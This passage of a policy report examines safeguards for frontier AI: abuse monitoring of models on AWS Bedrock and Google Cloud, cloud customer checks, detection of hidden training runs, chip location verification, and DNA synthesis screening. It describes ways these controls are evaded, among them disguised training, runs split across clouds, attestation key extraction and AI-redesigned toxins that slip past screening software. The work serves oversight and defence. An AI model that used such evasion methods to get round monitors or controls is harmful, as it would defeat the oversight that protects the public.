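By early November AWS had also changed the terms for Bedrock customers outside the scheme. In a newer version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS said it would keep all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and check it with automated classifiers. AWS staff might review whatever the classifiers flagged, and nothing would go to Anthropic. Until 31 December 2026, AWS would keep no traffic from customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

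By late November the same terms applied to Fable 5.2. In AWS's *Data retention*, the required setting is now called "aws_review". Customers who turned on "provider_data_share" in June can leave it on, but AWS no longer sends their data to anyone.

Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of offering these models, so it relies on AWS to do the reviewing. It can't read the traffic to judge whether AWS does this well. AWS knows more about its customers, which should help it recognise a stolen account, but Anthropic's staff know more about how people manipulate Claude.

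The larger loss is that no single company sees all of an attack that spans several clouds. If someone splits a hacking campaign between Bedrock, Google Cloud and an ordinary Claude account, each company may see only a third of it, and each third may look harmless. Under the June terms, Anthropic could have connected the three parts.

### Who does what under each arrangement

The table compares the main arrangements. Where the published terms don't specify who holds the encryption keys, we assume that the company storing the data does.

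| Arrangement | Stores the traffic | Holds the keys | Runs detection | Reviews alerts | Can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock before 9 June | Nobody | No stored data | AWS | Nobody | AWS |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock, June terms | Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
| Fable models on Bedrock, November terms | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only | AWS | AWS | No human review specified | AWS |
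| Fable models and OpenAI's main models on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google and the developer | Google | Google |
| Fable models bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or an eligible customer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, bought from Anthropic | Customer | Customer | Anthropic | Customer | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock or Google-managed Claude | Customer | Customer | AWS or Google | Customer | AWS or Google |

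Buying through Microsoft Foundry is the closest to buying directly from Anthropic, because Anthropic handles the data there. A company with zero data retention on Foundry has to create a separate Azure subscription to use the Fable models.

The last column covers removing a single customer. Anthropic can have a model withdrawn from a whole cloud, as it did in June, but removing one customer from Bedrock would require AWS to notice the misuse and act.

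### OpenAI's models and Google's addendum

AWS keeps less traffic from OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock than from Anthropic's models. It stores only what a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for no retention at all. This is better for privacy but loses much of the benefit of storing traffic. If every step of an attack looks harmless on its own, the classifier flags none of them, and AWS has no record of the steps to compare later.

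Google takes a stricter approach to some of the same models. Its Advanced AI Safety Addendum covers the Claude Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna families. Google logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and customers can't encrypt these logs with their own keys. Google and the developers run automated checks on the logs. Google's staff may read flagged prompts, contact the customer and suspend its access. An administrator has to accept the addendum before a project can use any of these models. A customer can avoid it only if the developer approves zero retention.

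A company using an OpenAI model gets much closer monitoring on Google Cloud than on Bedrock. The difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the model is just as dangerous on either cloud and a careful attacker would choose the one that keeps less data.

Google also gives large customers more privacy when they use its own model. For the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, Google stores the logs inside the customer's environment. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement with the company are exempt from human review by default.

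Google and Anthropic also give conflicting accounts of where the data goes. Google tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google may simply not have updated its page since June, but a hospital deciding whether it can lawfully send patient records to the model would need to know which account is right.

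### What customers objected to

The June terms upset many of Bedrock's customers. In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that companies had chosen Bedrock as a neutral intermediary between themselves and model developers. Without that neutrality, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

For regulated companies, sending data to Anthropic raised practical problems as well as questions of trust. They had to add Anthropic to their list of data processors, amend contracts and reconsider the legal basis for each use. A healthcare company may have had an agreement with AWS that let it send patient data to Bedrock, but no such agreement with Anthropic. Law firms and banks have their own rules about who may see privileged or non-public material. These customers could accept a review of suspicious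 traffic, but only by someone allowed to see it.

European customers also worried that American authorities could demand the data from Anthropic. That worry is reasonable, but it was a weak reason to prefer the old arrangement, since AWS is an American company too. Keeping no data protected those customers more than AWS's boundary did.

The complaint about notice is harder to answer. InfoQ reported that AWS released the data-sharing setting at the same minute as the models, without warning customers' security teams. AWS gave companies a way to block sharing across all their accounts, but put it in a subsection of the documentation without announcing it. The change also appeared in a different activity log from ordinary Bedrock events, so existing security alarms could miss it. Confidentiality has to be weighed against catching attackers, but a few weeks' notice would not have reduced safety.

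The safety argument justifies keeping traffic for the most capable models, but it doesn't show that the developer must be the one to keep it. Anthropic conceded this in both the September scheme and the November terms on Bedrock. It also had commercial reasons to do so. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

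### When the customer reviews alerts about its own staff

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a bank's security team has to investigate the bank's own employees and agents, which could be a lot of work. Suppose the bank has a million sessions a month, of which 20 involve serious misuse. If the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the team receives 16 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Anthropic hasn't published its error rates, so the real proportions could be much better or worse, but the bank has to pay for enough staff to check every alert.

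The bank's team can find out in minutes whether an employee was running an authorised break-in test, while an outsider would see only someone writing attack code. The team also has a strong reason to act quickly when a thief is using the bank's credentials, because the bank is the victim. The customer is probably the best reviewer for cases of stolen accounts and of agents that exceed their instructions.

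The arrangement is much weaker when the customer has a reason not to act. A manager may not want to report a star employee, or the person misusing the model may work on the security team that receives the alert. In the worst case, the company itself is behind the misuse and learns from the alert that someone has noticed. Anthropic reduces this risk by restricting the scheme to eligible organisations, although large, respectable companies have employed criminals.

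Anthropic also loses a way to improve its safeguards. If a bank employee finds a new way past the classifiers, Anthropic's researchers can't study the conversation unless the bank shares it. The same technique may then work in every other customer's deployment.

Another possible weakness is that the customer, who holds the storage keys and sets the access rules, can presumably shut the monitor out, by accident or on purpose. The safe response would be for the service to stop running if the monitor loses access. Anthropic did not explain in its September announcement what happens in that case.

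OpenAI has proposed a design that keeps the developer better informed. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing "Private Safety Processing" with its first customers. Customer data stays on the customer's own systems, or OpenAI stores it under keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it, so it would at least know that something had happened and could ask about it.

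Anthropic could add something similar without reading anyone's files. It could require customers to confirm within a few days that a person had looked into each serious alert, and to report whether the misuse was real. A customer could still lie, but it would have to do so in writing to a company that can cut off its access. Anthropic would also learn how often its alerts identify real misuse.

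## Cloud customer checks and chips that report where they are

The monitoring that Anthropic and its cloud partners negotiated works only if a model runs where its developer intended. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on rented chips without sending the developer any prompts. If a developer has released the weights openly, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model on rented chips too. A company that secretly trains a powerful new model may have no connection with any existing developer.

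All of these activities need chips, so a cloud company or chip maker may notice what no AI developer could. But the developer has little power to make them check, because it usually has no contract with the cloud company a thief chooses.

### What a cloud company can see without reading customers' data

Cloud companies charge by the chip and by the hour, so they already keep detailed records. The records listed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cover the types of chip each customer uses, the hours of use, how the chips are connected, and the power and network capacity they use. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), billing data alone can show whether a customer could have carried out a training run of a given size.

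| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Who signed the contract | Who owns or directs that company |
| Chips, hours and connections | The largest training run the customer could have done | Whether the customer did it |
| Power use | Long periods of heavy computing | Whether that was AI training or, say, a climate simulation |
| Network traffic | How much data moved, and to which addresses | What the data was |

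These records are much more useful for finding a large training run than for finding a stolen model. Running a stolen model looks like running any other model, and some openly released models fit on a single server with eight chips, which is a common rental. For a stolen model, the most useful record is the customer's identity, and it helps mainly when investigators already know about the theft and want to find the thief.

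### Telling training from other work

To check whether a customer is training a model, a cloud company can look at readings that its chips already produce. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. The runs included AI training, ordinary use of trained models, and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

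Training is hard to hide because the chip must compute how to adjust the model's weights as well as the model's answers. For the same amount of text, this takes about three times as much computation as just using the model. A customer can spread the extra work over time but can't avoid it.

The researchers also tested whether a customer could hide training from the classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and then retrained the classifier to recognise the disguises. In the hardest round, they used knowledge of the classifier's inner workings to design the disguises, and it detected 43% to 87% of those it had not seen before. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several chips. This result is more relevant to large runs, although the biggest test used eight chips and a large run uses tens of thousands.

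The classifier also mislabelled about 3% of non-training jobs as training. At that rate, a cloud company that checked 10,000 non-training jobs would wrongly flag about 300, in addition to the lawful training jobs it correctly identified. The company would do better to check only customers with enough chips for a very large run.

A cloud company can generally trust these readings because it controls the software that its customer's software runs on. A regulator can't rely on them to check the cloud company, or a developer with its own data centre, because whoever runs the machines could send false readings.

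Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead took measurements from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. A classifier used 930 five-second recordings to distinguish training, use of a trained model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When training was disguised in four different ways, the classifier detected at least 99% of it under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%, but the researchers designed that rule after seeing which disguise evaded the classifier. They tested only one chip, and a regulator would need access to the building to fit such probes and prevent tampering.

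### A training run split over three clouds

From October 2023 until January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Suppose a company wants to do a run of that size on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of an Nvidia H100.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

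With 30,000 chips, the run would take about 96 days. If one cloud company rented out all 30,000, it could tell from its bills that the customer might have reached the threshold. If the customer instead rented 10,000 chips from each of three companies, each would see about 960,000 chip-days, a third of the total, and none would see the threshold crossed.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who study how governments could regulate computing power, have proposed that cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at some fraction of the threshold. If the warning came at a quarter of the threshold, a customer who split a threshold-sized job evenly among three companies would trigger a warning at all three. If the customer used five companies, each would see only a fifth of the job and none would issue a warning. A lower warning level would catch that too, but it would also flag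 more ordinary customers.

The cloud companies could catch the split by comparing records, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends a way for them to share information. But they would still need to know that they shared a customer. If Alder Ltd, Birch Ltd and Cedar Ltd each rent 10,000 chips, the link between them may appear only in the ownership records of a fourth company. Rival cloud companies may also be reluctant to tell one another who their largest customers are, so it might work better for a government office to collect and match the warnings.

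Network traffic is another clue, because the three parts of the run have to exchange updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that this will be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information, and that newer training methods need fewer exchanges. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. But Rahman and Tajdari point out that Seferis and Fist's argument relies on each cloud company recognising that its own part of the work is training.

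Even perfect detection would help only if the threshold were in the right place. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large, monitored groups of chips, and it must be impossible to train a dangerous model below the threshold. Splitting a training run undermines the first condition, and more efficient training methods erode the second.

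### The 2024 cloud proposal and the November 2026 rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

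The identity checks were based on an order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports on the order of October 2023. Trump rescinded the second order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports but not for the identity checks. Even so, no final rule seems to have followed. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

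The government has instead used export controls to reach cloud customers. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), some chips can go to China only if the buyer checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The larger change came in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

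Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. Since then, a supplier has needed a licence to send such chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on these customers later. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

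The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they are networked to work as one. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the law firm expects the threshold to be one of the main issues.

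This limit is much harder to avoid than a threshold for total operations, because it restricts how much computing power is available at one time. In the split example, each cloud company rents out 10,000 chips, far above the limit, so the customer would have to spread the run over about 40 unconnected data centres to stay below it. However, the limit does nothing about an undeclared run by a European or American company, or about a stolen model on an eight-chip server.

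The rule does bring back part of the 2024 proposal by requiring data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. They must establish where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, but not what the customer is training.

### How a delay can show where a chip is

The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up somewhere else. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Someone still has to check that licensed chips stay at the location recorded in the licence.

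On-site inspections can be staged. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the group filled a site with non-working replicas bearing copied serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a law firm during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check that equipment runs and look for tampered labels. It also suggests asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within a day or two.

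A location check by response delay needs no visit:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment adds delays. A signal sent through the air can travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume a limit of 1,500 km.

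Reply times are too imprecise to find a building, but they can rule out a country. Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Singapore, and there is a landmark server nearby. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in China, although it could be in Malaysia. A slow reply shows very little, because the network might just be busy.

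GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

### What attestation adds, and where it can fail

The signature in the second step is a simple form of attestation. Without it, a smuggler could move the chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in its place. That computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it can't produce the signature itself, and forwarding the random number to Shenzhen would add the 26 milliseconds that the smuggler wants to hide.

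Attestation could also solve the problem of false readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could monitor an untrustworthy data centre if the chip signed its own power and temperature readings, nobody could alter the readings before they were signed, and the monitoring software could prove that it was the approved version. Rahman and Tajdari assumed these protections but did not build them.

All this depends on the key staying inside the chip and the chip running the right software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) casts doubt on whether current chips are secure enough. The H100 seems to have some protection against an owner reinstalling old software with known flaws, but the protection is probably too weak, and a secure version could require new chips.

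Research on ordinary server processors gives more reason for caution. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment to extract attestation keys from a server with an Intel processor. The attack required physical access to the machine, which makes it less worrying for someone renting a server from a reputable cloud company, but a chip smuggler has that access for years.

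Avellar and Grunewald note that the check also doesn't work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, when much smuggling could take place. Someone who controls the network can distort the delays, and someone who takes over a landmark can falsify the measurement.

A regulator also has to decide what to do about a chip that doesn't respond to a location check, which may be in China or switched off. Under current American proposals, the chip would keep working and investigators would have a lead to follow up. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that location checks would help enforcement by producing such leads and raising smugglers' costs. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings.

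A chip may pass through a distributor and several resellers, and it is often unclear who is responsible if it goes missing. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the buyer planned to divert the chips. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands, and having an independent company run the landmark servers.

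### The Chip Security Act and the fear of back doors

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require exporters to use some method of checking where advanced chips are. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to publish the final text in December.

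The committee's version gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The department can choose among methods, including response delay and "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise a smuggler has time to prepare. The Super Micro charges suggest this is a real weakness.

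A simple version of location tracking has already worked on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that the bill's tracking requirements are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" therefore looks weak. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, also said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. But Nvidia's software is optional, so smugglers won't install it.

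Nvidia has also said that it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. A foreign customer might worry that an American agency or a hacker could use the tracking feature to shut down its data centre. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area, and doesn't stop a company from adding either.

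The better reply is that a location check only needs the chip to sign a number and return it, which doesn't give the landmark any control over the chip or access to its data. The new software could still contain a flaw, so independent researchers should be able to examine it. Foreign buyers may distrust it anyway. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether such measures will preserve global trust in American technology.

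### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers have reason to worry about what their supplier could learn from closer monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their readings capture only the physical effects of computing and give no access to the customer's data or model. That holds at nine readings a second, but more detailed measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's structure, and even its weights, from physical signals such as a chip's magnetic field.

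In their results, accuracy barely changed when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, so as a compromise, an inspector could record much less detail and probably learn less about the model.

Identity checks raise the same concerns about stored documents as age checks do, but most customers could be exempt. The 2024 proposal would have covered a foreign student renting one small server. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* observes that relatively few organisations want large amounts of advanced computing power. A check that applied only to rentals above a certain size would exempt the student and still cover anyone capable of a very large training run.

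Location checks look cheap next to Nvidia's profits. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The bigger expense may be having a person investigate each suspicious reply. BIS already struggles to enforce its rules, and Avellar and Grunewald don't expect the $450 million the government has requested for it for 2027 to be enough.

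### Customers who move abroad

A customer who dislikes an American cloud company's checks can rent from a foreign one. This was a serious objection to the 2024 proposal, which applied to American companies and their resellers, because a foreign company could have advertised that it did not check its customers.

The November 2026 rule largely answers the objection for the customers it covers, because it applies to American chips wherever they are. A foreign cloud company that ignores it could lose its supply of new chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions. However, BIS still has to detect violations in data centres it may have no right to enter.

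Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* points out that an exporter has no direct control over a chip once the buyer resells it, while a cloud company can keep restricting who uses its chips. A customer who rents 5,000 chips from a company that checks identities and counts chip-hours is therefore easier to supervise than one who owns them. A strict rule could lose this advantage if it pushed that customer into buying Chinese chips instead, because no American cloud company would then check the customer's identity and there would be no American licence to withdraw.

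## DNA suppliers as a check on biological misuse

Someone who steals a model could run it on rented chips and use it to design a toxin without the cloud company noticing, but the design is only text. To make the toxin, the thief would usually need DNA that encodes it, and laboratories often order DNA online. The company that receives the order has a chance to stop the thief after every safeguard on the model has failed.

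Ordering synthetic DNA is routine for honest researchers. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), a language model helped design short strands of DNA meant to bind to three harmless human proteins. The researchers ordered the strands from Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), which checked the customer and the sequences under an industry protocol and US government guidance. IDT would presumably have run the same checks if the team had designed the strands by hand.

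An AI developer benefits from these checks without a contract with the supplier, but each company sees only part of what happens. The developer may see someone asking suspicious questions but not what they buy. The supplier learns who the customer is and what they want, which is why IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene. However, the supplier doesn't know what the customer has asked a chatbot.

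Some biological harm needs no made-to-order DNA at all, so even a perfect supplier would be a partial safeguard.

### What a supplier checks

A supplier first uses software to compare the ordered DNA sequence, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known pathogens and toxins, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. The supplier also confirms the customer's identity and checks whether their institution is legitimate and their stated research purpose makes sense.

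According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), a person reviews any order the software flags, and the supplier may ask the customer for a further declaration. The review is necessary because a match doesn't show bad intent. A vaccine laboratory, for example, can have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The reviewer has to decide whether the customer has such a reason, but the criteria for judging customers are often qualitative and open to interpretation, as Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

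Suppliers began screening DNA orders mostly on their own initiative. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the American government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), wrote a common protocol partly so that a customer refused by one member couldn't simply try another.

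### AI-redesigned proteins and the software update

Screening software has mostly looked for sequences that resemble known threats. AI design tools can propose proteins that have quite different sequences but may still work the same way, so researchers at Microsoft wondered whether the software would recognise them.

They first tried this in 2023 with ricin, a plant toxin, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety. Some DNA screening tools missed up to 100% of the redesigned versions, as Ticong (2025) reported in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the tools, tested 10,000 versions of a toxin and caught almost none of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

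The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October. The team used three open-source protein design models to generate 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins with a few viral proteins. They used structure-prediction software to judge which designs were likely to work, and gave the sequences to four developers of screening software. The co-authors came from Microsoft, the DNA makers IDT and Twist Bioscience, and four organisations that work on screening: RTX BBN, Battelle, Aclid and the non-profit IBBIS.

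Before the update, the tools missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. Afterwards they missed about 3%, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The improvement was large, but the 3% can't be compared directly with the earlier 100%, because the 3% covers the whole set and the 100% was the worst result for one toxin. The team worked quietly on the update for ten months and distributed it to DNA companies around the world before publishing, as Microsoft recounts in *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

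Nobody made any of the proteins, so the 3% refers to designs that might work, according to computer predictions. In a later laboratory study, researchers made redesigned versions of harmless proteins instead. The results suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and avoids detection by the updated software.

Publishing the work in full would have helped people who wanted to misuse it, but Science rejected the first version as too vague to reproduce. The researchers then gave the sensitive data to IBBIS, which decides what each applicant may see. The Tech reported that Science had never used such a system before. The arrangement makes safety depend on one more outside organisation, but it seems worthwhile because suppliers can get the data they need to improve their software without it being made public.

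### The 2026 follow-up

In July 2026 the team published a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They checked whether the four updated tools could still recognise a redesigned protein from short pieces of its sequence. The test used 5,505 hazardous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones.

Two of the tools did well without changes, even on pieces of 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), the length the American rules now use. A third missed too many hazardous sequences and a fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

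The researchers scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences that the tool labelled correctly, FP is the number of harmless ones it flagged, and FN is the number of hazardous ones it missed. A perfect tool scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. At 50 nucleotides the four tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8, which is a big difference for a supplier choosing between them. With equal numbers of hazardous and harmless sequences, a tool that labelled 90% of each correctly would score 0.8, and one that labelled 75% of each correctly would score 0.5.

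The test was also easier than it sounds because the team used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the earlier study. The results therefore can't show whether the 3% that got through has shrunk.

Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated tools work against the design software in common use, but that tools looking for resemblance will fail if design models become able to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes instead to predict what a sequence would do, starting with toxins. Wittmann and colleagues say that, as of July 2026, no supplier could use such a tool.

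The margin may not last long. In November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in AI agents over the previous six months meant many current screening protocols might be inadequate without further updates. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes screening, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

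### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026, 15 months after President Trump's deadline, the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy these materials from suppliers on a government list. To get on the list, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, the American standards agency, has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

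CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker. This change matters most to AI developers because it could produce independent evidence about suppliers.

| Place | Measure | Status | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
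|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Issued, with duties phased in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, and suppliers that sell to them | Loss of funding and five years' exclusion |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody | None |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Adoption expected in 2027 | Anyone selling or making synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | 5% of annual global revenue |

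The British and European entries are based on Zakaria and colleagues and Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. A European law would apply more broadly than the American policy because it would apply regardless of who funded the research.

The American penalties are serious for a university, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't apply to companies or private laboratories that take no federal money, and a criminal working alone wouldn't have a grant to lose. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

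Suppliers that serve both federal grantees and private customers may screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient. Those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials had already called for mandatory screening in June 2026, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Large American suppliers also support legislation, and they have a commercial interest in it because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't.

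NIST may struggle to carry out its duties under the policy, which are subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University said the agency had a great deal to do in a short time without certain funding, but he called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

### How much of the market screens

Using a map compiled by IBBIS, Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that can be identified from public information. The figure counts companies rather than orders, and a supplier may screen without advertising it. IGSC members are commonly said to hold around 80% of the market. Both numbers could be right if a few large companies make most of the DNA.

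IGSC members can also miss orders they should catch. Zakaria and colleagues cite an exercise in which a red team, posing as a customer with no laboratory, ordered material that should have prompted questions. Nearly all the suppliers shipped it, including nearly all the IGSC members the team tried. For an AI developer, this result is more worrying than the 3%, because the exercise tested suppliers' whole process and not just their software.

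Price competition also discourages screening. A supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster, and may attract customers whose orders other suppliers would flag. Free software could remove part of this advantage, though someone still has to pay people to review flagged orders. SecureDNA, described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, is free for suppliers and keeps their customers' orders private, and IBBIS offers an open-source tool.

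American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a rule covering the American market would change practice abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers. They think it could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. China, for example, has no national screening policy, but its large supplier BGI has joined the IGSC. The argument is plausible for a law that covers all American buyers but weaker for the November policy, which covers only federally funded ones.

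Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of them to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Judging by the IBBIS map and the red-team exercise, both goals are far from being met.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so no supplier sees the order. The machine's seller may have checked the original buyer once, but that check doesn't cover what the machine makes three years later or who buys it second-hand.

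The November policy deals with this by requiring new synthesisers to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The proposed European law would also require machines to have built-in screening.

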